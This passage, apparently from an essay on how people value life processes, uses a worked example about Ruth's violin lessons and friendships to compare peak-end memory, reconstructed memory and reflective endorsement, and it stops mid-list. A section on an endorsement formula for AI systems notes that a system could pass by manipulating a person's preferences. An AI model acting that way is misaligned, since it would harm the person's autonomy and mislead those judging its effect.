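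End effects in everyday life may be weak because the last day of a study doesn't end anything in the participants' lives. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people spent several hours getting to know a stranger. Those who believed the acquaintance would end that day judged the whole relationship largely by how they had felt in the last conversation. For those who expected to meet again, the two were unrelated. A final recital or a friendship-ending quarrel may therefore affect remembered value more than the last report of a four-week study does.

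### Ruth's peak-end scores

The next table applies the rule to Ruth. It treats each yearly average as one moment, although her real peak might be ten minutes of one recital. Researchers also have to decide how much time counts as the end. Fredrickson and Kahneman used the last ten seconds of a film, while *Are Retrospective Assessments Means of People’s Experiences?* used the last three reports of the final day.

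The last column uses a milder rule that weights the average at 70 percent and the peak and end at 15 percent each. These weights are invented, but they are closer to the everyday findings than a rule that ignores the average.

| Process | Total | Mean | Peak | End | Peak-end score | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violin course | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Easy friendship that ends in a quarrel | 10 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1.7 |
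| Friendship through illness, peak = most intense year | 1 | 0.2 | −3 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Friendship through illness, peak = best year | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 |

The easy friendship is worth twice as much as the violin course by the total, but only a quarter as much by the peak-end rule, because the friendship ended in a quarrel and the course ended at its best. The two are nearly equal on the mixed score. A forecast that Ruth will remember the violin far more fondly therefore relies on the strict peak-end rule, which the four-week data don't support.

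If "peak" means the most intense year, good or bad, the friendship through illness has a peak of −3 and comes last. If it means the best year, the friendship scores 2 and overtakes the easy one. Scharbert and colleagues compared both definitions and found that the best moment predicted memories better than the most extreme one in seven of nine models. But their participants were rating ordinary happiness over a month, and the cold-water trials had no good moment to choose, so neither settles which definition applies here. The friendship also continues after the fifth year, so Ruth may not think of that year as an ending.

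Now suppose Ruth takes violin lessons for a sixth year and rates it +1. Her total rises from 5 to 6 and her mean stays at 1. Her peak is still 4, but the end is now 1, so her peak-end score falls from 4 to 2.5. The mixed score also falls, from 1.9 to about 1.5, which is below the easy friendship's score. A friend who cared only about Ruth's memories would tell her to stop after the recital, and she would miss a year she would have enjoyed.

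## How people remember courses and relationships after years

The case for stopping after the recital relies on studies in which people looked back over minutes, days or weeks, but Ruth will be looking back over five years. She will have forgotten most of the lessons, and she may have told friends about the violin so often that, when asked about those years, she bases her answer on the story she usually tells.

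*Recalling Experiences* (Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt, 2020), a study of how couples remember their satisfaction with each other, describes a model by the psychologists Robinson and Clore. In this model, people asked about the recent past can recall particular episodes, but when the period is more distant they rely increasingly on general beliefs about themselves and about that kind of situation. Ruth's memory of her first year may then depend mostly on what she believes about beginners and about her own patience.

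### Working backwards from the present

In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people work out what their past was like by starting from how things are now and adjusting for how much they think such things change. If Ruth thinks a person's taste in music is fixed, she will assume she always enjoyed the violin. If she thinks lessons transform people, she will assume she started far below where she is today.

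A simple formula, which is an illustration and not Ross's own, makes the idea concrete:

R₁ = w × u₁ + (1 − w) × (u₅ − c)

R₁ is how Ruth remembers her first year. The average she recorded was u₁ = −1 that year and is u₅ = 4 in her fifth year, the present. c is how much she believes her enjoyment has risen, and w is the weight she gives to what she really remembers.

Suppose w is 0.5. If Ruth believes that her enjoyment has not changed, she remembers the first year as a pleasant 1.5. If she believes that it has risen by 7 points, she remembers the year as −2, which is worse than it was. She remembers it accurately only if she believes that her enjoyment has risen by 5 points.

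The same process can therefore make the past look better or worse than it was. This is a weakness in the theory, because it can explain almost any error afterwards. Researchers can test it properly only if they find out what people believe about change before asking them to remember.

Still, someone who has forgotten how she felt about her relationship two years ago can often make a decent guess from how she feels today. Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt cite correlations of 0.61 to 0.69 between satisfaction measured two years apart in couples who stayed together.

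### A study-skills course

In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, Conway and Ross (1984) tested the idea on students who wanted to study better. The students first rated their study skills. Conway and Ross then randomly assigned them to a short study-skills course or a waiting list, and later asked them to recall their original ratings.

Students who had taken the course recalled their earlier ratings of their skills as lower than they had been. Students on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course did not improve grades, but the students who took it later remembered their grades for that term as better than they had been. They apparently expected a course to help and, seeing little sign of improvement in their present skills, convinced themselves they had improved by remembering their earlier skills as worse.

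Random assignment makes this good evidence. The two groups wanted the same thing and differed only in whether they had taken the course, so the course and the expectations that came with it must have changed what they remembered. But the course lasted weeks and didn't work. Ruth, by contrast, can play the violin after five years of lessons and could not at the beginning, so she has no need to invent progress, though she could still exaggerate it.

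Conway and Ross also asked about ability, whereas Ruth's remembered value concerns how good the lessons were. To infer one from the other, she would need a further belief, such as that people enjoy what they are good at. Even then, her overall rating could fall or rise. If she averages the years, remembering the first as −2 instead of −1 lowers the course's mean from 1 to 0.8, but if she values the course for how far she came, remembering a worse start raises its value.

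### Couples, over weeks and over years

Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt collected data much more often. In their larger study, 510 people in couples answered five short surveys a day for four weeks. They used sliders from 0 to 10 to rate how they felt about the relationship, how annoyed they were with their partner, and how frustrated or satisfied they felt in the relationship. Of these people, 486 also gave usable ratings of the whole four weeks on the same questions, typically within a few days of the end.

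| Question | Average at the time | Remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling about the relationship (10 = exceptionally good) | 7.25 | 7.23 |
| Annoyance with partner (10 = strong) | 0.85 | 1.72 |
| Frustrated or satisfied (10 = satisfied) | 7.20 | 7.21 |

On average, people remembered their satisfaction almost exactly but remembered their annoyance as twice what it had been. Part of the doubling may come from the questionnaire. The slider for the remembered rating started in the middle of the scale, while the slider in the daily surveys had no starting value, and annoyance was the only question with true answers close to zero. The researchers also removed ten people who had probably misread the direction of the annoyance scale, and some milder misreadings could remain.

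As in the everyday-happiness studies, the plain average was the best single predictor of memory. Adding the last day, the last week or an especially good or bad stretch raised the explained variation by less than 3 percentage points in every case.

How people felt about the relationship when they looked back made a larger difference. Among people with the same four-week average, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a general relationship questionnaire at the time of recall remembered feeling about 0.66 points better about the relationship. The difference was only 0.32 points when the researchers used scores from the same questionnaire completed before the four weeks began. This is what one would expect if people partly base their memory of past feelings on how they feel now.

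Five surveys a day miss most of what happens between two people, perhaps including an argument at midnight. Someone who is unhappier at the end of the month than her daily ratings suggest may therefore be remembering events that no survey recorded, rather than misremembering the month. Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt acknowledge that a remembered rating can sometimes be the more valid one for this reason.

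Four weeks is also very short for a relationship. For longer periods, they review Sprecher (1999), Karney and Coombs (2000) and Karney and Frye (2002), which compared how people later thought their relationship had changed with ratings they had given along the way, over intervals from six months to ten years. In all three studies, people recalled more favorable change than their own ratings showed.

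An earlier meta-analysis counted overestimating a relationship's improvement as a rosy memory of the relationship. Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt point out that it can mean the opposite. Suppose Ruth rated a friendship 2 three years ago and rates it 2 today. If she now believes that it has improved by a point, she must remember the earlier friendship as a 1, lower than she rated it at the time. The two Karney studies asked about past levels, and people remembered them as lower than they had originally rated them. Sprecher asked only about change.

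Karney and Coombs followed marriages across three decades. In the later part of the study, people's recollections resembled their current satisfaction. Of the three studies, it is the longest in which current feelings appear to influence memories. None of the three covered friendships, which may differ. Spouses plan to stay together and so have a motive to believe their marriage is improving, while a friend can drift away without deciding to.

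### Recorded and recalled life satisfaction

Far larger samples exist for satisfaction with life as a whole. *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (Prati and Senik, 2020) used a British survey that interviewed the same people every year. Participants rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7, then said whether they were more satisfied than a year ago, less satisfied or about the same. Researchers can therefore compare the change each person reported with the change in their rating since the previous year. The analysis covers 111,894 yearly answers from 20,269 people.

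| | Less satisfied | Same | More satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change between the yearly ratings | 27.7% | 46.0% | 26.3% |
| Change people reported | 16.5% | 58.2% | 25.3% |

The ratings fell slightly more often than they rose, but people reported improvements about one and a half times as often as declines. Their reports matched their ratings in a little under half the cases.

The errors depended heavily on how satisfied people were when they answered. Prati and Senik estimated probabilities for an employed, married woman of average age and income who had given the same rating two years in a row. If she gave a 6 both times, she had a 34 percent chance of saying she had become more satisfied and about a 5 percent chance of saying she had become less satisfied. If she gave a 3 both times, the chances were about 4 percent for more satisfied and 34 percent for less.

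A coarse scale accounts for some of the mismatches. Someone whose satisfaction rises from 5.1 to 5.4 will answer 5 both times and can truthfully say she is more satisfied. But Prati and Senik argue that rounding should hide about as many declines as improvements. Rounding also doesn't explain why satisfied people would err in one direction and dissatisfied people in the other.

The order of the questions is a bigger worry, because people rated their satisfaction just before the interviewer asked whether it had changed. A woman who has just said she is satisfied might answer "more satisfied" without trying to remember last year. Prati and Senik told the Association for Psychological Science that their results indicated "a certain confusion between feeling happy and feeling better." If people were confused about what the question meant, their answers are weak evidence about memory.

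In 2016, participants in a German study who had rated their lives every year chose from nine simple drawings the one that best showed their satisfaction since about 2006. Prati and Senik examined nearly 6,000 participants whose 2006 and 2016 ratings were within one point of each other on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who picked the steadily rising line had an average satisfaction above 8. Those who picked a drawing with ups and downs that ended lower than it began averaged about 6.5, and those who picked the steadily falling line averaged lower still.

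Because the analysis allowed a one-point difference, some people who picked the rising line had in fact risen from 7 to 8. The pattern was similar, though less precise, among the 2,676 people who gave identical ratings in both years.

The German participants' memories of those ten years were partly accurate, though distorted to fit the present. When Prati and Senik averaged the yearly ratings of everyone who had picked a given drawing, the result usually looked like the drawing, especially for the steady rises and falls.

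In a French survey, people rated from 0 to 10 how satisfied they had been a year earlier. Respondents in June 2017 had an average satisfaction of 6.6, and different respondents a year later recalled an average of 6.4 for that date. Nobody's memory could therefore be checked against their own earlier rating, but the difference runs in the same direction as the British one. *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), the later version of the work, added a survey from the United States, which brought the total to more than 60,000 adults, and reported the same asymmetry between happy and unhappy people.

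These results seem to conflict with those from the couples. Satisfied partners remembered the past month as better than they had reported, whereas satisfied Britons remembered last year as worse than the present. Ross's theory can reconcile the two. Over four weeks, people have little reason to think that anything has changed, so they remember the past as similar to the present. Over a year or ten, they assume some change, so they start from the present and adjust for it. But neither team measured what people believed about change, so this explanation was made after the fact.

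Prati and Senik suggest two reasons why happy people might assume they have become happier and unhappy people might assume they have become less happy. One is self-image. A happy person likes to think she is on the way up, and an unhappy person would rather believe she once had better days than that she has always been miserable. The other is that a person who can't remember how happy she was may guess that she was about as happy as most people, which is less happy than a happy person is now and happier than an unhappy person is now.

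The two accounts lead to different forecasts for Ruth. If she is guessing from an average, a reminder of her first year, such as a recording of her playing, should reduce the error, but it may not help much if she is protecting her self-image.

### Wrong memory or changed scale

A third possibility is that people remember correctly but now use the rating scale differently. Prati and Senik (2026) explore this explanation of their earlier results in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* Someone whose life has improved may now rate by a higher standard, and so give a correctly remembered year a lower number than she gave it at the time.

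Health researchers use this idea in the "then-test". After a treatment, they ask patients to rate again how they were before it, and they treat any difference from the original rating as a change in the patients' standards.

The same explanation fits the study-skills course. A student who has just learned what good notes look like may decide that her original rating was too generous. Conway and Ross asked students to recall their original ratings, not to give new ones, which counts against this explanation. But a student who has forgotten her rating has to reconstruct it, and she has only her new standard to judge by.

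Prati and Senik report two pieces of evidence that people's happiness scales change over time. Most of the people they asked said that what they meant by 0 and 10 had shifted. When the researchers used recalled ratings to correct for such shifts, life events explained 1.5 to 2 times as much of the variation in people's happiness as before, and the effect of having a child became positive.

That result is less decisive than it looks, because parents who believe a child improved their lives will remember life before the child as worse, and this alone could turn the effect positive. Events would then explain the corrected ratings well because people had used those events to reconstruct the past. Prati and Senik themselves say that the available data can't distinguish a shift in the scale from a real shift in satisfaction, and that no study has definitively separated the two.

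A researcher studying Ruth's memory could avoid some of the trouble by asking questions that don't depend on a scale. She could ask roughly how often, if ever, Ruth had wanted to skip practice in the first year, and check the answer against the practice diary.

### Added years and remembered holidays

Ross's theory concerns how people recall an earlier state. The ending might separately affect how Ruth rates the whole course. In three studies reported in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001), participants judged lives that differed in length and ending. They rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. They also rated a terrible life as more desirable with extra years that were still bad but less so.

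Averaging would produce both results, since mildly pleasant years lower the mean of a wonderful life and less bad years raise the mean of a terrible one. But the effect was stronger when the milder years came at the end of a life than when they came in the middle. A simple average doesn't depend on the order of the years, so this difference is evidence that the ending itself affects how people judge a life.

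But it isn't evidence about memory, because the participants were judging descriptions of whole lives, not recalling years they had lived through themselves. The ending may also stand out more in a description than it does to the person who lived through everything else. The studies would therefore apply more directly to Ruth's sister, who has only heard about the lessons, than to Ruth if each had to judge whether the lessons were a good idea.

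Holidays are closer to Ruth's situation because people live through them and remember them, though they last days. Kemp, Burt and Furneaux (2008), in *A Test of the Peak-End Rule with Extended Autobiographical Events*, had 49 students text their happiness each day of a holiday and later asked them how happy it had been overall. The peak-end rule did not predict their answers especially well. How they had felt on the most memorable or most unusual day predicted them at least as well.

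Geng and colleagues (2013) found that the end of an experience affected people's evaluations less after a long delay than soon afterwards. If the last day of a holiday loses its influence within weeks, the final recital of a violin course may not still dominate Ruth's memory of the violin several years later. But the last day of a holiday is usually spent packing, while the recital was probably the most unusual evening of the course, so it could stay in her memory for that reason even after its position at the end stops mattering.

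### When the friendship has not ended

The violin course has a last lesson, but Ruth's friendship with the friend who was ill continues after the fifth year, so anyone who applies the peak-end rule to the friendship has to decide what counts as its end. The obvious choice is the most recent year. The table shows how this choice affects the friendship's scores if someone asks Ruth about it after the fourth year and again after the fifth.

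| Asked after | Total | Mean | Peak-end score, peak = most intense year | Peak-end score, peak = best year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | −1 | −0.25 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Year 5 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 2 |

One good year raises the mean by 0.45 points and both peak-end scores by 2.5. Under the peak-end rule, the remembered value of an ongoing friendship is very unstable, because each new year becomes the end and the previous year stops counting unless it was the peak.

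Another option is to leave the end out of the formula, because the friendship hasn't ended yet. This fits the experiment with strangers, whose last conversation didn't matter if they expected to meet again. A third option is to use the end of a phase. If Ruth thinks of the illness as a phase that ended when her friend recovered, the recovery is an ending even though the friendship goes on. Which option applies depends on how Ruth divides up her life, so a forecaster would have to ask her.

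The peak is no easier to find. The best part of a friendship may be a whole summer in which no single day stands out. Monthly ratings would show that summer, but the highest single rating might come from a birthday dinner that Ruth barely remembers.

While a friendship continues, it is also hard to distinguish the effect of the end from the effect of present feeling, because the latest months are the end of the record so far and also determine how Ruth feels about her friend today. The two effects can be told apart only once the relationship is over. Suppose Ruth rates the easy friendship a week after the quarrel and again three years later, when she is no longer angry. The ending is the same both times, so if her rating goes up, the quarrel's place at the end can't be the reason, and her present feeling probably is. If her rating stays low, the ending has had a lasting effect.

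The wording of the question also affects the answer. People naturally ask about an ongoing friendship in general terms ("How are things with her?"), which invites a general description of the friendship rather than an account of the past five years. *Global reports of well-being overestimate aggregated daily states of well-being* compared people's general descriptions of their lives with their daily reports over an ordinary two-week period. People described their lives as more satisfying and more meaningful in general than they did day by day, and as fuller of both positive and negative emotions. Ruth might likewise describe the friendship through illness as both more rewarding and more painful than her ratings indicated.

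### Which influences have evidence over years

Among the possible influences on Ruth's memory, her feelings when she is asked have the strongest long-term evidence. It covers one year in Britain, ten years in Germany and longer periods in marriages. But nearly all of it concerns life satisfaction and couples, and it is clearer that present feelings affect memory than in which direction.

Over years, people also tend to see more improvement in their relationships and in their lives as a whole than their ratings show. It is less certain that their theories of change cause this error. Conway and Ross produced the error experimentally, but with a short course. The longer studies found a pattern of errors that such theories would explain, but they didn't measure the theories.

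The only evidence that endings shape how people judge periods of years comes from people judging lives other than their own. When people remember their own experience, the evidence for endings comes from episodes lasting minutes to weeks, and it is weaker for more ordinary episodes. No study has tested whether peaks matter over years. These studies also did not test the effect of retelling, and the couples, who mostly looked back within days, had little time to turn the month into a story.

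A forecast that Ruth will remember the violin fondly because of the recital is therefore an extrapolation. A safer forecast is that she will remember the course fondly if she still enjoys playing when asked, and that she will probably describe her first year as worse than her diary does. Both predictions could fail if she has stopped playing by then and hardly thinks about the violin, because she would have little current feeling about it on which to base her memories.

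## Reflectively endorsed value: what a person stands by after thinking it over

Ruth can check some of her memories against her practice diary and bank statements before she decides whether the violin course was worth it. A verdict based on the facts, the reasons and the alternatives counts as reflectively endorsed only if at least one alternative was something she could realistically have done and she gives the same verdict when asked again later.

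Like remembered value, life satisfaction and present approval are easy to mistake for endorsement. Life satisfaction is a judgment about a whole life, so Ruth can be satisfied with hers and still conclude that the violin was a mistake. Present approval is how she feels about a process now. If she says in her third year that she is glad to be learning, she may just have had a good lesson, and she doesn't yet know how the course will end.

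Absence of regret is also different from endorsement, because Ruth may have no regrets only because she has never thought about the alternatives. She can also regret something and still endorse it. For example, she may be sorry about every evening she missed with her children while visiting her ill friend, and still think she was right to go.

### A fully informed self

Some philosophers define a person's good as what she would want if she knew everything relevant. As Loeb (1995) quotes it, Peter Railton's influential 1986 version defines it as what she would want herself to want if she had full and vivid information about herself and her circumstances and made no errors of reasoning.

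The phrase "want himself to want" matters because the fully informed person is advising the real one. A fully informed Ruth would know every violin concerto by heart and might be bored at a concert, but she might well want the real Ruth, who has never heard most of them, to go.

Richard Brandt's related test keeps only the desires that would survive thorough criticism by facts and logic. Hawkins writes in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* that Brandt limited the facts to the accepted science of the person's day and publicly accessible evidence. Most other theories of this kind set no such limit.

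Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains that the idea is attractive because people often think they could judge their options well if they could see all their possible lives at once and know what each would be like. She then gives two arguments against the idea, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review.

One problem is that the fully informed self who advises a person may care about different things than she does. To understand how a tactless person hurts her friends, her advisor has to be able to feel what the friends feel. If the real person lacks that empathy, the advisor's wishes may not matter to her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself wants her to.

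Rosati also argues that no single advisor could appreciate all the lives. Choosing between two flavors of ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity does. Fully appreciating either life requires already being a certain sort of person. To appreciate both, an advisor would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

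Ruth faces a choice like this. If she had stopped visiting her friend in the fourth year, she might never have learned to sit calmly with someone in pain. She stayed and finds some of those afternoons precious, but if she had left, she might find even a description of them unbearable.

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) concluded that the approach is unworkable. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations these theories remove are fundamental to how people value things. For example, Ruth's final recital was wonderful partly because she had never played for an audience before. An advisor who already knew what it is like to be a concert soloist couldn't experience the recital that way.

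She might live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, so that she would experience each recital without memories of recitals in other lives. But to compare the lives, she would have to remember them all at the end, and her memory of being a soloist would then affect how she remembered Ruth's evening.

These objections are strong against literally full information. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, and that her arguments don't refute more modest theories. If "fully informed" means knowing everything the person is capable of knowing, the advisor doesn't have to appreciate lives that are closed to that person. Requiring a theory to rank every pair of lives also seems too demanding. If a fully informed Ruth couldn't choose between two lives, perhaps neither is better.

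A more practical reason for a forecaster to prefer the modest version is that the fully informed Ruth will never exist, so nobody can check a forecast against her verdict.

### The actual person, with enough information

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Wayne Sumner (1992) wrote that a person's life is going well when she can endorse or affirm it in terms of her own priorities. He rejected the view that only feelings matter. People tend to be hurt and angry when they discover that an achievement or someone's affection was an elaborate deception, and he took this as a sign that they cared about how things really were.

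In a 1996 book, Sumner added that the endorsement must be informed and autonomous. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, explains the first condition with a well-known example. A businessman dies satisfied with his life, believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his company is sound. He did not know that his wife was unfaithful, that his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, and that his partner was stealing from the firm.

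Sumner requires a person to have information only about the parts of her life that clearly matter to her, and she has enough when nothing further would change her assessment. He doesn't tell her how to react to what she learns. Suppose Ruth discovers that her easy friend spent time with her mainly to use her holiday apartment. She might say that the friendship was a sham, or that they had three very good years anyway. Either answer could be correct, because Sumner leaves the judgment to her.

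The autonomy condition rules out endorsements that result from coercion, indoctrination or exploitation. Sumner had in mind people who say they are satisfied with very little because they have never had the chance to form their own values.

Petersen doubts the information condition. In his example, a stranger points a toy gun that you think is real at you, counts to ten and walks away. Because your terror depended on a false belief, Petersen reads Sumner as implying that you were not badly off at the time. That implication is hard to accept, but it is a problem only for a theory that treats informed endorsement as the whole of a person's welfare. If Ruth spent a month grieving because a doctor wrongly said her friend was dying, the grief still lowers the experienced value of that year, whatever she later concludes about the friendship.

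Petersen also finds it unclear which of a person's later, informed assessments has authority, and this criticism is harder to answer. A businessman who learns the truth might call his life a farce that week and a good life ten years later, with no new facts in between. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* raises a similar problem for theories on which a person's preferences determine what is better for her. If her preferences change, these theories need another basis for choosing which ones count.

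Hawkins argues that people can be informed and autonomous and still judge their lives badly. One of her examples is Celie, the heroine of Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*, who stays for years with a husband who beats her and calls her stupid. Celie presumably knows that some women leave such men. Hawkins thinks Celie could learn every relevant fact, including how capable she is, and still not value her options as she should.

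Sumner hoped that the autonomy condition would deal with some such cases. He thought the most promising test was one proposed by the philosopher John Christman, which depends on whether a person would have resisted acquiring a value if she had paid attention to how she was acquiring it. Hawkins replies that a girl whose loving parents raise her to obey men might not resist even then, because she trusts her parents and has no other values on which to base an objection.

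Ruth may have grown up believing that a good woman looks after the sick. If so, she may endorse the visits partly for that reason, and Christman's test would probably not exclude her verdict. The influence of her upbringing matters more for judging whether the friendship was good for her than for forecasting what she will stand by, because she will endorse the visits either way.

Unlike idealized reflection, actual reflection also draws on only part of the evidence, and people's answers depend on how they are asked. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people favor a medical treatment more when told the chance of surviving than when told the equivalent chance of dying. Their preferences also shift with the order of the questions and whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

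Ruth might therefore reach one verdict if a researcher begins with what she gained from the violin and another if the researcher begins with what she gave up for it. She would be adequately informed both times, and Sumner's conditions don't determine which order the researcher should use.

### Fulfilling values over time

In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, the philosopher Tiberius starts from what people value rather than from an overall verdict. In her account, people value something when they have a coordinated pattern of emotions and motivations toward it and think it matters to how their lives go. Someone who values being a parent plans time with her child, enjoys it, is disappointed to miss the child's ballet recital, and considers how well she has done as a parent when she judges how her life is going.

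On this theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person fulfills her values over time. Those values must suit her emotions, be possible to realize together, and be ones she sees as making her life go well. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, a book on the theory, an appropriate value is also one the person reflectively endorses. Reflection therefore enters earlier than it does for Sumner, since it tests the values themselves.

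This gives Ruth more definite questions than whether she approves of the past five years. She can ask which of her values the friendship served and how well she met the standards of those values. Tiberius points out that success by such standards is usually more than a matter of opinion. If Ruth values being a reliable friend, she can look up how often she canceled.

Fulfilling one value as far as possible may not be the best plan. Tiberius imagines Bob, who values his work and his family and would probably do worse by giving up either than by achieving somewhat less in both. By the same reasoning, Ruth can't judge her daily practice only by how well she now plays, because the practice also took time from other things she values.

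Tiberius thinks a person's values can fit together in several ways, so no single life is best for that person. She told the University of Minnesota Alumni Association that people are unlikely to change the basic things that matter to them but can change their standards of success. For example, Ruth might take up the violin hoping to join a quartet and five years later be content to play for her family. Those years would look like a failure by her first standard and a success by her second, which is one way a process can change the person who judges it.

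The reviewer finds Tiberius unclear about what happens when a person's feelings don't come to match their judgment. If Ruth firmly believes that music is worth the effort but never stops dreading practice, the dread may mean that she never really valued the violin, or it may only make it harder for her to fulfill a value she does hold. An interviewer would have to ask her which it was, and she might not know.

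### A procedure for asking

A researcher can't give Ruth full information but can make it harder for her to answer from a vague impression. The following procedure is a proposal based on the conditions above.

1. Before Ruth sees any records, the researcher asks her to rate the process from memory. This preserves her remembered value, which the rest of the procedure may change.
2. The researcher shows Ruth her own dated record, such as diary entries, messages, bills and moment ratings.
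3. Ruth lists reasons for and against the process in her own words. Only then does the researcher mention anything that she has left out.
4. They go through the realistic alternatives, meaning things that Ruth could have done at the time with the money, skills and obligations she had.
5. Ruth gives a verdict and her main reasons for it.
6. After two weeks or so, the researcher asks again without reminding Ruth of her first answer.
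7. The researcher records whether the verdict held, changed or never formed.

The researcher can steer Ruth most easily through the choice of records. If the researcher picks out the recital program and a proud message to her sister, Ruth will probably approve of the violin. A safer method is to draw some days at random from each year and let Ruth add any others she considers important.

Under Sumner's test, a person has enough information when learning more would not change their verdict. Nobody can prove this, but the researcher can track how much each new batch of information changes Ruth's rating. Suppose she rates the violin course 8 out of 10 from memory, 6 after reading the bills, 6 after reading the diary and 6 after discussing alternatives. The researcher could reasonably stop there, but would have to continue if the last batch had moved her from 6 to 3.

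Recording the reasons is as important as recording the number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some values may have no common scale. If Ruth can't say whether being able to play is worth more than the evenings she missed, "no verdict" is a better record than a score of 5.

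The evidence is weakest on the alternatives. The diary shows what practicing was like, but nothing shows what Ruth's evenings with her children would have been like instead, and she may picture them as happier than they would have been. The researcher can at least show her some ordinary evenings at home from the same years.

Asking Ruth again after a delay helps identify verdicts that depended on her mood. But she may also repeat a verdict because she has already given it. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. If Ruth had no firm view of the violin before the interview, her first answer may have created the view she repeats two weeks later.

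A researcher can't find out what Ruth would have said if the reasons had come in the opposite order, because the first interview could affect her answers in a second. With several hundred participants, the researcher could assign the order at random. If the two groups gave clearly different verdicts on average, the difference would show how much the order affected the average verdict.

### Endorsement as a formula

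Kanwal and Tran use D(τ; θ_T), their measure of a person's dissatisfaction by the light of her final preferences, to limit what an AI system may do to her over time. The course of events she judges includes what the system does and how it presents things to her. A way of acting is admissible only if

D(τ; θ_T) < ε

where ε is a tolerance for dissatisfaction. With a tolerance above zero, the person doesn't have to approve of everything that happened.

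Kanwal and Tran point out that the result depends on when the period ends. Suppose an AI system advises Ruth on how to support her ill friend, D runs from 0 to 10 and ε is 3. At the end of the fourth year, Ruth is exhausted and wishes she had phoned instead of visiting, so D is 6 and the advice fails. At the end of the fifth, D is 1 and the advice passes. Kanwal and Tran mention that endorsement could instead be required over a window of time. If D were averaged over a window covering both years, it would be 3.5 and the advice would fail.

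They leave open how to obtain D from a real person (by an interview or by inference from behavior), how large ε should be, and which parts of the past count as open to revision. For example, if Ruth is allowed to imagine only a different violin teacher, she might be quite content with the course, but if she is allowed to imagine never having started, she might not be.

They also don't say how to combine the layers of preference they distinguish: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. At the end of the fourth year, Ruth may want a rest more than anything and also want to be the sort of person who keeps visiting. D could be high or low, depending on which layer counts for more.

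Even with those decisions made, D would only compare what happened with revisions that were readily available, so it would not measure how good a process was. If Ruth's friend had been ill and Ruth could have done nothing better, D would be low however miserable the years were. A wonderful holiday could have a higher D if there was an obviously better hotel next door. The formula also sets only a pass mark, so it doesn't rank two processes that both pass.

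A system could also lower D by changing Ruth's mind instead of improving her life, for instance by persuading her that she had never cared about her evenings. Kanwal and Tran try to prevent this with a separate limit on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. They leave the choice of baseline open too, and without one, we can't tell how much of Ruth's contentment came from the system.

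### Ruth's verdict

Suppose Ruth goes through the procedure for all three processes a few months after the fifth year. From memory, she ranks the violin course first. After reading the records, she ranks the friendship through illness first, and she ranks it first again two weeks later.

Her messages from the fourth year show that in most weeks she was the only visitor apart from her friend's brother. Her friend has since told her that the visits kept her going. Ruth says she wants to be someone who doesn't disappear when things get hard, and that she now knows her friend better than she knows almost anyone.

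She also has reasons against the friendship. She was short-tempered at home that year and missed too many evenings with her children. The realistic alternative was to phone every Sunday, which would have spared her most of the bad afternoons. Even after seeing the −3, she says she would not have chosen to phone instead of visiting, although she would have asked other friends to share the visits.

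She can't settle the order of the other two. In the first interview, she puts the violin second because she had wanted to play since childhood and now can. In the next interview, she puts the easy friendship second because the messages reminded her how good its first three years were, before the quarrel. The researcher records that only her first choice stayed the same.

| Process | Experienced value (total) | Remembered value (peak-end score) | Reflectively endorsed value |
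|---|---|---|---|
| Violin course | 5 | 4 | Second or third |
| Easy friendship that ends in a quarrel | 10 | 1 | Second or third |
| Friendship through a friend's long illness | 1 | −0.5 or 2 | First |

The easy friendship ranks first in experienced value, the violin course ranks first in remembered value under the peak-end rule, and the friendship through illness is the one Ruth stands by after thinking it over. The violin course's ranking is the least certain because it depends on the strict form of that rule.

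Her verdict rests partly on what the friendship gave her and partly on what her friend needed, so it isn't only a judgment about her own welfare. Tiberius discusses the similar case of Dahlia, who gives all her time and money to fighting climate change at the expense of everything else she values. Most people would say that Dahlia sacrifices her well-being. Tiberius agrees, because Dahlia gives up long-term fulfillment for what she values most at the moment. The reviewer isn't convinced, since someone whose values make the cause urgent enough might be unable to live well without serving it.

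A researcher can avoid resolving this by asking Ruth both whether she stands by the friendship and whether it was good for her. She might answer yes to the first question and hesitate over the second, in which case a simulation that forecast a confident yes to both would be wrong about the second.

Learning one fact could also have reversed Ruth's verdict. If her friend had later admitted to finding the visits tiring and being too polite to say so, Ruth might well have ranked the friendship last.

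## When the process changes the person who judges it

By the time Ruth ranks her three processes, two of them have changed how she judges. Five years of lessons have taught her to hear when a note is flat, so she holds her playing to a standard she didn't have as a beginner. Visiting her friend through the illness has brought them closer. When she endorses the lessons or the visits, her approval comes partly from how they changed her.

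This is a problem for the common reasoning that one should do something because one will be glad to have done it.

### The argument from later gladness

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asked when this reasoning works. She uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, which doesn't require feeling happy about it. Applied to the violin, the full argument runs:

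1. If Ruth takes the lessons, she will later prefer having taken them.
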